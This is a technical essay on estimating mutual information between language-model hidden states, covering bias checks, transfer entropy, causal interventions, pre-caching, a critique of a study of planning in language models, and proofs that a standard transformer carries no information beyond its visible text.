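None of the estimators passed all three tests. The generative estimator was unreliable when the images shared little information, and the critic-based estimators were unreliable when they shared a lot, so a researcher should run the tests in the range where the real estimates fall.

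A related check uses nested blocks of later states. If one block contains another, the larger block must share at least as much information with the earlier state as the smaller one does. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates in a 2024 study of text broke this rule. The study's estimate of the information shared between the first 50 positions and the next 50 was higher than its estimate for the first 50 and the next 150.

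These tests cannot confirm the scale of an estimate. A procedure that always returned half the true value would pass all of them, and only a planted signal would expose the error.

### Dependence that is already in the text

The fifth check repeats the measurement on a copy of the network with random weights, because Xiang's decay experiment showed that an untrained network's states also contain some information about the prompt.

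The sixth check is for dependence that comes from the text itself. A novel that mentions a ship at token 100 is more likely than other novels to mention one at token 600, so the states at those tokens would share information even in a network that could not look back at earlier tokens.

Chen and colleagues measured this dependence in two ways. The first was the mutual information between two single tokens a distance d apart, in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia articles. This mutual information falls as a power law, d^(−α), which is much slower at long distances than an exponential decline. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* reports the same pattern for part-of-speech tags. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) uses a measure other than mutual information and finds that it falls roughly as 1/d in ten collections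 of text and speech from six language families.

The token-pair result depends on a correction. Without it, the curve levels off at long distances, which could reflect either very long-range dependence or plug-in bias. Chen and colleagues removed the plateau by fitting a power law plus a constant and subtracting the constant. The corrected points lie on a straight line in a log-log plot, but the fit assumed a power law and would have removed a real plateau too. Repeating the estimate on shuffled pairs would have measured the bias without relying on the fit.

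Chen and colleagues' second measure was the information that the two parts of a passage share. They estimated it by having Llama 3.1 405B assign a probability to the second part with and without the first part available, then averaging the difference in log-probability. When the first part made up a third or a quarter of the passage, the fitted growth of this estimate with passage length L ranged from L^0.67 to L^0.83, so doubling the length multiplies it by about 1.6 to 1.8. All four fits give roughly 700 bits for a passage of 1,000 tokens. The researchers think the true exponents are higher, because a model captures less of the dependence in longer passages.

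The second measure is the better baseline for hidden states because a state can reflect every token before it. Showing that two states share more information than two tokens do would therefore prove very little. Comparing token pairs can also overstate how much memory a model needs. If a text repeats one random token throughout, any two positions share the same amount of information, however far apart they are, but a model would have to store only one token.

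A study can get a baseline directly by running the network on the later passage alone. The network then computes the later state without access to the earlier passage, so any information that state shares with the earlier one comes from the dependence between the two passages. If the estimate is higher when the network processes the whole text, the later position has received information from earlier positions, though not necessarily from the state under study.

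### Transfer entropy and directed information

An estimate can pass all six checks and still not show that one state influenced another, because both may depend on the same text. Two well-known quantities try to separate influence from shared causes by conditioning on the past. Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000. For two series X and Y, it measures how much the past of X helps to predict the next value of Y for someone who already knows the past of Y:

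T(X → Y) = I(Y_t; X_1, …, X_(t−1) | Y_1, …, Y_(t−1)).

Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y repeats each toss one step later. Then the transfer entropy T(X → Y) is 1 bit and T(Y → X) is 0, while the mutual information between a toss and its copy is 1 bit in either direction.

Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, also includes the current value of X and adds up the contributions over the whole series:

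I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Y_t; X_1, …, X_t | Y_1, …, Y_(t−1)).

Both quantities fail when every state is a function of one text. Let X_t be h(t, 10) and Y_t be h(t, 20), and let the text be 100 tokens, each one of two words with equal probability. A useful measure would show that, on a fixed text, layer 10 influences layer 20 but not the reverse.

By the injectivity theorem, the past states of either layer identify all the past tokens. The past of X therefore adds no information to the past of Y, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero, as it is from Y to X for the same reason. Directed information also fails, but for a different reason. The current state of either layer reveals the current token, which carries 1 bit at each position, so the directed information is 100 bits in each direction. For ordinary text, it equals the entropy of the text.

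Adding noise or using codes makes the values less trivial, but it also lets a shared cause affect the estimate again. Suppose the code for layer 10 at token 60 keeps the name "Fido", the code for layer 20 at token 60 omits it, and layer 20 at token 61 retrieves it from the start of the text. The layer-10 code then helps predict the layer-20 code at token 61, even if no attention head at token 61 attends to token 60. Measuring transfer entropy from a high layer to a low one on a fixed text gives some idea of the size of this error.

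### Changing a state and measuring the effect

The reliable test of influence is to change the earlier state and leave the text alone:

1. Run the network on a text and record the later state, such as h(150, 30), and the next-token probabilities at token 150.
2. Run it again with the same tokens, but change h(100, 20) when the network reaches it.
3. Let the network compute everything that follows from the change. By the one-way rule, only states above layer 20 can differ, at token 100 and later.
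4. Measure how far the later state has moved, relative to the usual distance between states at that layer. For the output, measure the divergence Σ p log₂ (p/q), where p and q are the probabilities before and after. If two tokens go from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, this is 1.2 bits.

The tokens have to stay fixed. If the model generates text freely, changing an internal state might alter the token sampled at position 101, and the different text could then account for the entire effect at position 150. A related experiment recomputes the key-value cache from the visible text to test for influence that does not pass through that text.

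There are three common ways to change the state. Overwriting it with the state from another text shows whether the later computation follows the new content. For example, if the other text was about a cat, the model may now predict "meow". Deleting the state, by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, shows whether the later computation needs it. A state of all zeros never occurs in normal use, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing content. The average is usually a milder replacement. Adding noise at several strengths shows how sensitive the later computation is to the state. A change of the same size in a random direction, or at a position that should not matter, serves as the control for all three.

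A positive result proves that the state has influence, but the network may still use the state when the result is negative. For example, several positions may hold the same name, and deleting one copy may change nothing because the later position reads another. Changing all the suspected copies together can reveal this redundancy.

Interventions can also make mutual information causal. If a coin toss decides which of two values to write into the earlier state, the toss is independent of the text, so any information the later state carries about the toss must have come through the change. As with Xiang's two prompts, though, any effect at all gives the full 1 bit, so the size of the effect, or the usable information about the toss, is more informative.

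### Preparing for later tokens, or helping by accident

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why an earlier state holds something useful to later positions. In pre-caching, training leads the model to compute something at token 100 that is useful only later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict token 101 also happen to help at later tokens. Intervening on the earlier state would reveal influence in both cases.

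Pre-caching can arise because the prediction at token 150 uses keys and values from token 100. Ordinary training therefore adjusts the computation at token 100 partly to improve the prediction at token 150. Wu and colleagues blocked this part of the training signal, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier states, but training no longer shapes those states to improve later predictions. The increase in loss over ordinary training, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

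They first built a task that calls for computing values before they are needed. Each position n receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is x_n when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers when it is on. A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10x_n) at position n, where the value has no immediate use, and adding up the stored values later. Otherwise, it must compute ten sines at once in the second layer.

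The ordinary models learned to store the values. Linear probes could recover sin(10x_n) from the state after the first layer, and they could not have computed it from x_n, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. The ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary models stored the values even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given value.

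For natural language, they trained models with the GPT-2 Small architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| New model that reads the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| Past keys and values set to zero | 5.33 |

Access to past states lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats per token, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit. The third model could use all its computation to predict the next token because another network supplied its past states, but this lowered its loss by only 0.02 nats. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models. But sequences of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation, so the result is weak evidence about long documents.

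Among Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. These models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so part of their gap may come from the disruption of switching training methods. The gap also depends on the task. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary GPT-2 model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which could use the extra positions for computation, but hurt the myopic one.

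*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at token 150 may also appear at token 100, where it has no use. Myopic training does not remove this effect. The researchers tested the explanation on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, which represents even some squares that have no bearing on the next legal move. For these squares, the estimated contribution of circuit sharing was 2.9 to 9.9 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching (95% intervals). Finding an apparently useless feature in an early state is therefore not enough to show that the model is preparing for later tokens.

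Monea, Godey and colleagues (*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, 2026) tested whether predicting the next token and storing information for later compete within one hidden state. They inserted an extra position after every token. The token's own position stores keys and values for the rest of the text, while the extra position makes the prediction, and its keys and values disappear after a short window. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats in models of 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Much of the gain came from the additional computation. Separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats at every size, compared with a model that had the same extra positions but did both jobs in one of them.

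That is as small as the gain of Wu and colleagues' third model, and it suggests that storing material for later only slightly worsens the current prediction. The benefit of storing it is larger. When Monea and colleagues nearly tripled the size of an ordinary model, from 131 to 379 million parameters, the loss fell by 0.21 nats. The two studies used different text, but by this standard the 0.12 nats that myopic training added to GPT-2's loss is substantial.

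## A study worked through: how far prefix states inform later decisions

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to study how far ahead language models plan. In *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, they estimated how much information the hidden states of a prompt share with states the model computes later. The paper's appendices give enough detail to check most of the steps. In 2026, they presented a revised version, *Internal Planning in Language Models*, at the machine learning conference ICLR.

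The researchers call the prompt the prefix. For a prefix of T tokens and a model with L layers, the last-layer state h(T + k, L) sets the probabilities of the token at T + k + 1, so they call it a decision state. The lag k is counted from the last token of the prefix. They asked how much information the prefix states share with decision states at increasing lags, whether prefix states reflect correct answers that the model does not give, and which parts of the prefix share the most information with the decision. They trained their own models for each task, most of them with the 12 layers and 768-number states of GPT-3 Small.

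### From hidden states to codes

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prefixes and collect the states of every layer except the last. In the shorter of two path-finding tasks, one prefix gives 70 × 11 × 768 = 591,360 numbers on average. Collect the decision states separately.
2. Train a vector-quantised autoencoder on each kind of data. An encoder network turns a block of states into one short vector, and the autoencoder swaps that vector for the nearest one in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. A decoder network then tries to reconstruct the whole block from the codebook vector alone.
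3. Record the number of the chosen codebook vector as the block's code. For the first question, K is 256 for prefixes and 64 for decision states.
4. Count how often each pair of codes occurs and apply the plug-in estimator.
5. Divide each result by the largest one in the same experiment, which gives the normalised mutual information.

Training mainly minimises the squared reconstruction error. Additional loss terms push the codebook vectors apart and penalise using only a few of them. The researchers trained each autoencoder once per task and used it at every lag, so differences between lags cannot come from retraining.

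A normalised value of 0.2 means that two codes share a fifth as much information as the most closely related pair in the experiment. It could stand for 1 bit out of 5, or for 0.02 bits out of 0.1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer relative values because absolute values depend on the size of the codebook and on the detail the codes discard. Absolute values therefore shouldn't be read as properties of the hidden states, but they are still worth reporting, because without them a reader cannot tell a large effect from a tiny one or compare the heights of curves from two tasks.

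The codes discard a great deal. The table gives the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between a block and its reconstruction, divided by the length of the block:

| Task | Error for prefix codes | Error for decision codes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Path-finding, short | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Path-finding, long | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Errors of this size are unsurprising when one of 256 labels represents hundreds of thousands of numbers. Such a label carries at most 8 bits, while identifying just the two intermediate nodes of one short path takes log₂(26 × 25) = 9.3 bits. By contrast, *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* compresses images to 16 numbers and texts to 32, and reports nearly perfect reconstruction. That result justifies treating the information between the compressed versions as the information between the originals.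 The planning study lacks this justification, so its values are at best lower bounds.

Which information the codes discard matters more than how much they discard. Each autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its own block, so nothing in its training favours keeping what the two blocks share. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024), the paper that introduced Latent-MI, gives the example of two variables that each have thousands of independent dimensions, of which only one pair is related. Compressing the variables separately would probably lose that pair. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) shows this problem with artificial data in which each variable has 30 private signals and the two share one. When principal component analysis compressed each variable separately to one number, it recovered the shared signal poorly,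 even when that signal was about as strong as the private ones. A regularised form of canonical correlation analysis, which compresses the two variables together, recovered it almost perfectly at every strength.

### What the validation can detect

To validate the pipeline, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built a case with a known answer. They drew a label A from 1,024 equally likely values. A second label B equals A with probability p and otherwise takes one of the other 1,023 values at random. The labels share

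I(A; B) = 10 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 1,023 bits,

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Each value of A stood for the 84,480 numbers that a model computes from one random prefix of 10 tokens, and each value of B for a single last-layer state. The researchers turned both into codes and plotted the normalised mutual information against p.

For every codebook size, the values rose with p, as they should, and larger codebooks brought the curve closer to the exact one. Two harder versions gave each label 16 different prefixes, which were one-token edits of a single prefix in the first version and unrelated in the second. The values kept the same order in both versions.

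The correct order is weak evidence, because almost any fixed pair of codes would produce it. One can also describe B as a copy of A with some probability and an independent random draw otherwise. Whatever the codes are, their table of pair probabilities is then a mixture of the table for perfect copies and the table for unrelated labels. Mutual information measures how far the mixture is from the unrelated table, and it cannot fall as the share of copies grows. Suppose each code recorded only whether the label was odd or even. It would discard nine of the ten bits and still pass:

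| p | Exact value (bits) | Exact value, normalised | Odd-or-even code, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The improvement with larger codebooks is better evidence because it shows that the codes distinguish more of the labels as the codebook grows. In the simplest version, however, the blocks differ only by label, so any code that reconstructs them well has to identify the label. Real prefixes differ in many ways that are irrelevant to a later decision. A harder test would hide a small shared signal, such as a passcode, in otherwise varied text and check whether the codes preserve it.

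### Grammar text and path-finding

The first task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, given prefixes of 8 to 24 tokens. The full sentences had 16 to 67 tokens. The normalised mutual information between the prefix code and the decision code was highest at lag 0 and fell to about a fifth of that by lag 10. It fell just as rapidly in a model with twice the layers and more than 0.3 billion parameters. It also fell rapidly, though slightly more slowly, in a model trained by multi-token prediction, which rewards predicting several upcoming tokens at once. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues concluded that the models plan only a few tokens ahead on this task.

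At lag 0, the exact prefix states determine the decision state, because the last layer computes it from them. At later lags, only the random choice of tokens adds uncertainty. The fall to a fifth therefore combines two effects that the experiment does not separate. The continuation becomes less predictable, and the 8 bits of the prefix code may describe features that matter for the next token but not for later ones. Some of the shared information may also be about prefix length. With 17 equally likely lengths, two codes that both reflect the position in the sentence could share up to 4.1 bits for that reason alone.

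In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the edges of a graph in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. Correct paths have two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long version. The information that the prefix code shared with each decision did not decline steadily along the path. In the short version, the code shared more with the decision about the second intermediate node than with the one about the first. In the long version, it also shared a comparatively large amount with later decisions.

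The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also mention that the second node is less uncertain once the edges are known. The way they generated the graphs supports the second explanation. The goal always has exactly two neighbours, one on each correct path, while in the short version the start has at least four. The intermediate nodes have random labels from 3 to 28, so identifying one takes 4.7 bits. Knowing the goal's neighbours leaves two candidates for the second node, which gives 3.7 bits about it. Knowing the start's neighbours gives at most 2.7 bits about the first. The prefix states would therefore contain more information about the second node even if the model had only stored which nodes are next to the endpoints.

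The same pipeline produced a steep decline in one task but not in the other. This contrast still shows that the prefix codes hold information relevant to later steps when the prompt fixes those steps. However, the model could have selected the second node only after writing the first, since the edges are still in the visible text at that point.

### Alternative paths and decoys

Each graph contains two correct paths. It also contains decoys, which start at node 1 and have the same length but never reach the goal. For problems that the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information the prefix code shares with the correct path that the model did not write, and divided this by the information it shares with a decoy:

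| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token prediction | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, which the researchers interpret as awareness of alternative solutions. The paths share no intermediate nodes, so simple overlap cannot explain the result. Plug-in bias cannot explain it either. That bias pulls ratios toward 1, so the true ratios are probably higher.

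A simpler explanation is again that the prefix code reflects only which nodes are next to the goal. The last intermediate node of the unused correct path is next to the goal, and no decoy node is, so such a code would favour the unused path even if the model had never traced that path back to the start. A decoy that reached the goal but not the start would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers calculated the ratios for short and long paths differently, so the fall from 7.60 to 1.45 does not show that longer paths weaken the effect. For short paths, they trained another autoencoder to give each whole path one of 512 codes. For long paths, they measured the information shared with each node separately and averaged the results. Ratios within each column are comparable, and in both columns the more accurate model has the higher ratio, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a relationship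 between accuracy and the ratio.

### Recent blocks and late layers on web text

The last experiment used an 8-layer model with states of 512 numbers, trained on web pages. The researchers divided the final 192 tokens of each prefix into 12 blocks of 16 and gave every block in every layer one of 1,024 codes. Each decision state again got one of 64 codes. The most recent block and the last layer shared the most information with the decision, while earlier blocks and lower layers shared less but still an appreciable amount. The 2025 version presents these results as evidence about planning and concludes that the model relies mainly on recent computation. The abstract of the 2026 version is more cautious and describes the analysis as a separate use of the pipeline.

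The last-layer result shows why "relies" is too strong. By the one-way rule, last-layer states before position T have no influence on what the model generates. If they still share more information with the decision than lower-layer states do, it must be because they and the decision reflect the same text in a similar form.

At lag 0, the most recent block in the last layer also includes the decision state, because it covers positions T − 15 to T. The experiment's highest value may therefore come from comparing a state with a block that contains it, and every other value is expressed as a fraction of that one. The overlap disappears at lag 1, but the same pattern of recent blocks and late layers remains.

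The decline over earlier blocks is easier to believe, but it may reflect web text more than the model, because nearby passages have more in common than distant ones. The study includes no comparison with an untrained network or with codes of the raw text.

### The size and sign of the bias

The finding that early blocks still share something with the decision depends on small values, which plug-in bias can imitate. For 1,024 block codes and 64 decision codes, the bias is about

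(1,023 × 63) / (2N ln 2) = 46,490 / N bits

for N pairs:

| Pairs counted | Average pairs per cell | Bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 640,000 | 9.8 | 0.07 |
| 4,600,000 | 70 | 0.01 |

The middle row uses the number of sequences the researchers trained each autoencoder on. The paper does not report how many pairs they counted, only that the samples were very large compared with the number of codes. If the largest estimate were 1.5 bits, unrelated blocks would have a normalised value of about 0.31 with 100,000 pairs and 0.05 with 640,000. The bias would be smaller if many of the codes were rarely used. A run with shuffled pairs would have measured the bias directly.

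The appendix of the revised version adds the bias correction where it should subtract it. It cites two papers that give the correct direction. *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples* (Treves and Panzeri, 1995) identifies the bias as upward, and Panzeri and Treves (1996) describe calculating the bias and subtracting it. With 100,000 pairs, adding the correction would increase the error from 0.46 bits to 0.93 bits.

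The mistake probably had little effect on the results. Most of the reported values are uncorrected plug-in estimates, which it would not affect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used an estimator by Liam Paninski, which controls estimation error in another way, and found essentially identical values. If their software had added a large correction that it should have subtracted, the two methods would have disagreed, so either the bias was small or the minus sign is only a misprint.

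### How much comes from the last position

The second formula matters more, because a conclusion depends on it. Within the most recent block, the researchers wanted to know how much the first 15 positions tell us about the decision beyond what the last position already does. Call the codes for the first 15 positions A, the code for the last position C and the decision code D. By the chain rule,

I(A; D | C) = I((A, C); D) − I(C; D).

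The formula in the appendix subtracts a different term:

I((A, C); D) − I(A; D).

This equals I(C; D | A), the information that the last position adds to the first 15. The result was about 0.3 on the normalised scale, well below the values for the whole block, and the researchers concluded that most of the dependence comes from the last position. But a low value means that the last position adds little. Suppose the whole block shares 1 bit with the decision and the formula gives 0.3 bits. The first 15 positions then share 0.7 bits with the decision. The last position alone might share anything from 0 to 1 bit, so the quantity the researchers wanted could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit.

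They did not measure I(A; D) directly either. They assumed that shifting the positions by one makes no difference on web text, so the first 15 positions share as much information with the decision at lag 0 as the last 15 share with the decision at lag 1. They then replaced the last 15 with the full block of 16, so the reported value is the block's value at lag 0 minus its value at lag 1. A drop of 0.3 in one step shows that the block is more informative about the immediate decision than about the next one, which the main results already showed.

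The derivation also wrongly treats the code for a block of 16 as the pair (A, C). That code is a single label out of 1,024, and neither A nor C can be recovered from it. Even the correct identity would need separate codes for A and C, and joint counts of all three codes.

The conclusion may well be right. The residual stream is a running total, so h(T, ℓ) is a component of the decision state h(T, L). The researchers could test the conclusion by giving h(T, ℓ) its own code at each layer and comparing I(C; D) with the value for the whole block.

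### Does the method avoid the problems of probes?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a probe's score mixes what the states contain with what the probe learns, and that mutual information avoids this because it does not introduce a new model. But the encoders in their pipeline are new models. They are neural networks with up to millions of weights, and different encoders or codebooks would give different values.

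The encoders do have one advantage over a probe. They are trained only to reconstruct hidden states, without information about which prefix goes with which decision, so they cannot memorise the pairings. However powerful the encoders are, the true mutual information between the codes cannot exceed that between the states. A probe is trained on the pairings and can memorise them, but testing it on new texts reveals this.

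The counting step is a simple probe. It uses a lookup table of observed frequencies to predict the other code from the block code. The plug-in estimate is the number of bits this gains over a baseline that ignores the block code, scored on the same pairs that filled the table. With 1,024 and 64 codes, the table has 1,023 × 63 = 64,449 more free parameters than the baseline, so it overfits, which biases the estimate upward. Filling the table from half of the texts and scoring it on the other half would remove the upward bias, but the estimate would then tend to be too low.

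The researchers also object that rescaling a target can change usable information without limit. This objection applies to probes with a fixed variance. Their own encoders have a related weakness because they are trained to minimise squared error. If one coordinate were a thousand times larger than the others, the codes would describe little else. The researchers normalise each state as a whole, which does not prevent this.

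Their strongest argument is that they compare lags with everything else fixed, so a change in the value must come from a change in how the two codes are related. That is true of the codes, but the codes may preserve one kind of information better than another. If a prefix code keeps the grammatical role of the last word and drops the topic, the value will fall rapidly with lag even if the hidden states carry the topic for hundreds of tokens. A probe trained separately at each lag can use whatever information is useful at that lag, so the two methods miss different information and work best together.

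### What a replication on a reasoning model would need

The researchers suggest extending their analysis to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, where the question is more pressing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between evidence that hidden states encode later reasoning before the model writes it and evidence that the written steps remain crucial for problems with several parts. The paper uses probes to study this tension across a range of tasks. A version based on codes could compare states at the end of the question with decision states hundreds or thousands of tokens into the reasoning.

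The number of independent problems would limit the size of the codebooks. Pairs from the same reasoning trace are not independent, so each trace should supply one pair per lag. Keeping the plug-in bias below 0.01 bits would take 4.6 million traces with codebooks of 1,024 and 64 codes, 286,000 with 64 codes in each, and 16,000 with 16 in each. At 5,000 tokens per trace, even the smallest design would require about 80 million generated tokens. Small codebooks are therefore the practical choice. The usual benchmarks contain far too few problems, so the problems would have to come from a generator or a very large collection.

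Coding a whole prefix would also be much harder. In gpt-oss-120b, a prefix of 1,000 tokens produces about 100 million numbers below the last layer, about 170 times as many as in the short path-finding task. A block of 16 tokens in one layer has only 46,080 numbers, so it makes sense to code separate blocks in a few chosen layers.

The replication should include a second set of codes, trained to preserve what the two blocks share. Latent-MI does this by training the compressed version of each variable to predict the other variable. If the decline with lag were slower with these codes than with reconstruction codes, the original decline would partly reflect information the autoencoders discarded. The random directions that Conklin and colleagues use to simplify states would make an easy third comparison because they need no training.

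Repeated sampling would give a reference value that the original study lacks. For each of several hundred prefixes, the researcher generates about 200 continuations and records the decision code at each lag. The information that the exact prefix carries about a decision is the entropy of the decision code across all prefixes minus its average entropy within a single prefix. With 16 codes, 200 continuations keep the error near 0.05 bits. If this value is 2 bits at a lag of 500 tokens and the prefix codes account for only 0.1, the decision was largely predictable from the prefix, but the prefix codes left out most of the information needed to predict it. If the value is also 0.1, the prefix did little to determine the decision.

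A replication should report every value in bits, along with the entropy of each code, the number of pairs and the usual baselines: shuffled pairs, the raw text and an untrained copy of the network.

Finally, a replication would have to change the prefix states to find out whether the model uses them. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied rhyming couplets in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A linear probe could decode the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, but when they replaced the states there, only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In a reasoning model, the states to change first are those whose codes share the most information with a distant decision, with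 the tokens in between held fixed.

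## Influence that does not pass through the visible text

Two hidden states can share information simply because both reflect the same words, so a stricter test conditions on those words. Let V be the visible text, meaning every token the model can still attend to when it computes the later state. The question is whether

I(h(t, ℓ); h(t + k, m) | V) > 0.

If the mutual information between an earlier and a later state, conditional on the visible text, is greater than zero, the later state contains information about the earlier computation that nobody could work out from that text, even with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power.

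### Why an ordinary transformer gives zero

For an ordinary transformer that keeps all its text, the value is exactly zero. The proof works upward through the layers:

1. The embedding h(s, 0) at each position s is a function of the token there.
2. Suppose the layer ℓ − 1 states at all positions up to s are functions of the tokens up to s. Layer ℓ computes its keys, values and queries from those states using fixed weights, and its feed-forward block adds nothing from outside. So h(s, ℓ) is also a function of the tokens up to s.
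3. Repeating step 2 covers every layer. Once V is known, nothing about h(t + k, m) remains uncertain, so its conditional entropy is zero.
4. Conditional mutual information is never negative and cannot exceed that entropy, so it is zero too.

The proof also covers generated text. The sampler is random, but it affects later computation only through the token it draws, which is part of V. The result is zero even for the feedback architectures that pass more than a token from one position to the next, because everything they pass is computed from earlier tokens.

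The key-value cache does not change the result, because software can discard it and rebuild it from the tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache. The paper's formal result is that the cache adds no information once a layer's hidden states are known, and the proof above shows that the same holds once the text is known.

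Rounding is the exception, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached and cache-free generation on grade-school mathematics problems, using three models and 16-bit numbers. The two versions always diverged within 128 tokens, but no tokens changed when 32-bit numbers were used.

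These differences were repeatable on the same hardware, so the text and the software still determined them. On a public service, they vary from run to run. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation to changes in how many requests the server processes together. The cache then stores rounding errors that the text does not determine, and these carry over into later states. Since mutual information does not depend on the size of a difference, even tiny errors could add many bits to its exact value. Keeping the number of requests processed together constant and using 32-bit numbers removes most of this problem.

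### Estimating the value with a random secret

The conditional value is hard to estimate directly because V may be thousands of tokens long and each text usually occurs only once in a sample. Conditioning on something coarser, such as a topic label, would let shared words produce false positives. An ordinary transformer is a good test case for any estimator, because the true value is zero when conditioning on all its text.

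A random secret avoids the difficulty. Suppose an experimenter draws a secret S independently of V and puts it where it affects the earlier computation but not the visible text. If Y is the later state, the chain rule gives

I(S; Y | V) = I(S; (Y, V)) − I(S; V) = I(S; (Y, V)) ≥ I(S; Y).

The information a probe can decode about the secret from the later state alone is therefore a lower bound on the conditional information, and the experimenter doesn't have to model the text. The best experiments all use some version of this design.

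### Reusing earlier computation

A transformer's cache stores results computed at earlier positions, and later positions use them instead of working everything out again from the words. This is consistent with the zero result, because a stored result can save computation without adding information. For example, a stored answer to 17 × 24 adds no information for someone who knows the question, but it saves them from multiplying.

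In an example from *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), the prompts contained a field that could change, such as the status of an order, and asked for a decision that depended on it. The models stored the conclusion that followed from the field (for example, that the request should be denied) at a few later positions, mostly punctuation and line breaks. When the experimenters changed the field and updated only its own keys and values in the cache, the decision was barely affected, because later positions still attended to the old conclusion.

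*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures such influence by taking the derivative of the top-layer states at the same and all later positions with respect to one earlier state, then averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts. The published average combines all lags. Computing it separately for each lag would show how far the influence reaches, even in a model whose conditional mutual information is zero throughout.

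### The secret word in Hangman

The zero result has a counterpart in behaviour. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and another player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* whether a language model can host the game when only the public conversation carries over between turns. A reasoning model may choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat software deletes that reasoning after each reply.

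Suppose the conversation so far fits both "crane" and "crate", and the player guesses N. A host has to say yes if the secret word is "crane" and no if it is "crate". The model's reply depends only on the public conversation, so the probability of a yes is the same for either word and cannot be right for both. In the notation used here, I(secret; reply | public text) = 0.

This argument requires the word to be a free choice. A model that always chose "crane" could meet the paper's definitions of secrecy and consistency, and so could a model that derived the word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule. Either model can work out the word again at every turn, so it doesn't have to remember anything. The theorem rules out remembering a choice that the public text and the model's weights do not determine.

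To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates, all of which fitted the clues and one of which was the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed only that one. They also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the range of pass rates for four models from the gpt-oss and Qwen3 families, with 50 games per model and condition:

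| What carries over between turns | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Qwen3-32B had the lowest scores in the last two rows because it tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, not because it failed to retain it.

The successful models stored their secrets as private text, which the model could see but the player could not. This text is part of V, so the conditional value is still zero. Hangman requires something to persist besides the public text, but private text is enough.

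### Designs that can exceed zero

The value can be positive if text that shaped the model's current state is no longer visible to the model, or if something other than text shaped that state. The table compares conditioning on the visible text with conditioning on a complete log that includes all deleted tokens. It does not account for rounding errors.

| Design | Given the visible text | Given a complete log |
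|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with all its text | Zero | Zero |
| Text deleted or edited, later cache kept | Can be positive | Zero |
| Limited attention window in every layer | Can be positive | Zero |
| Recurrent state | Can be positive | Zero |
| Reasoning in vectors, without randomness | Zero while the prompt is visible | Zero |
| Reasoning in vectors, with random noise | Can be positive | Can be positive |
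| Activations injected at random | Can be positive | Can be positive |

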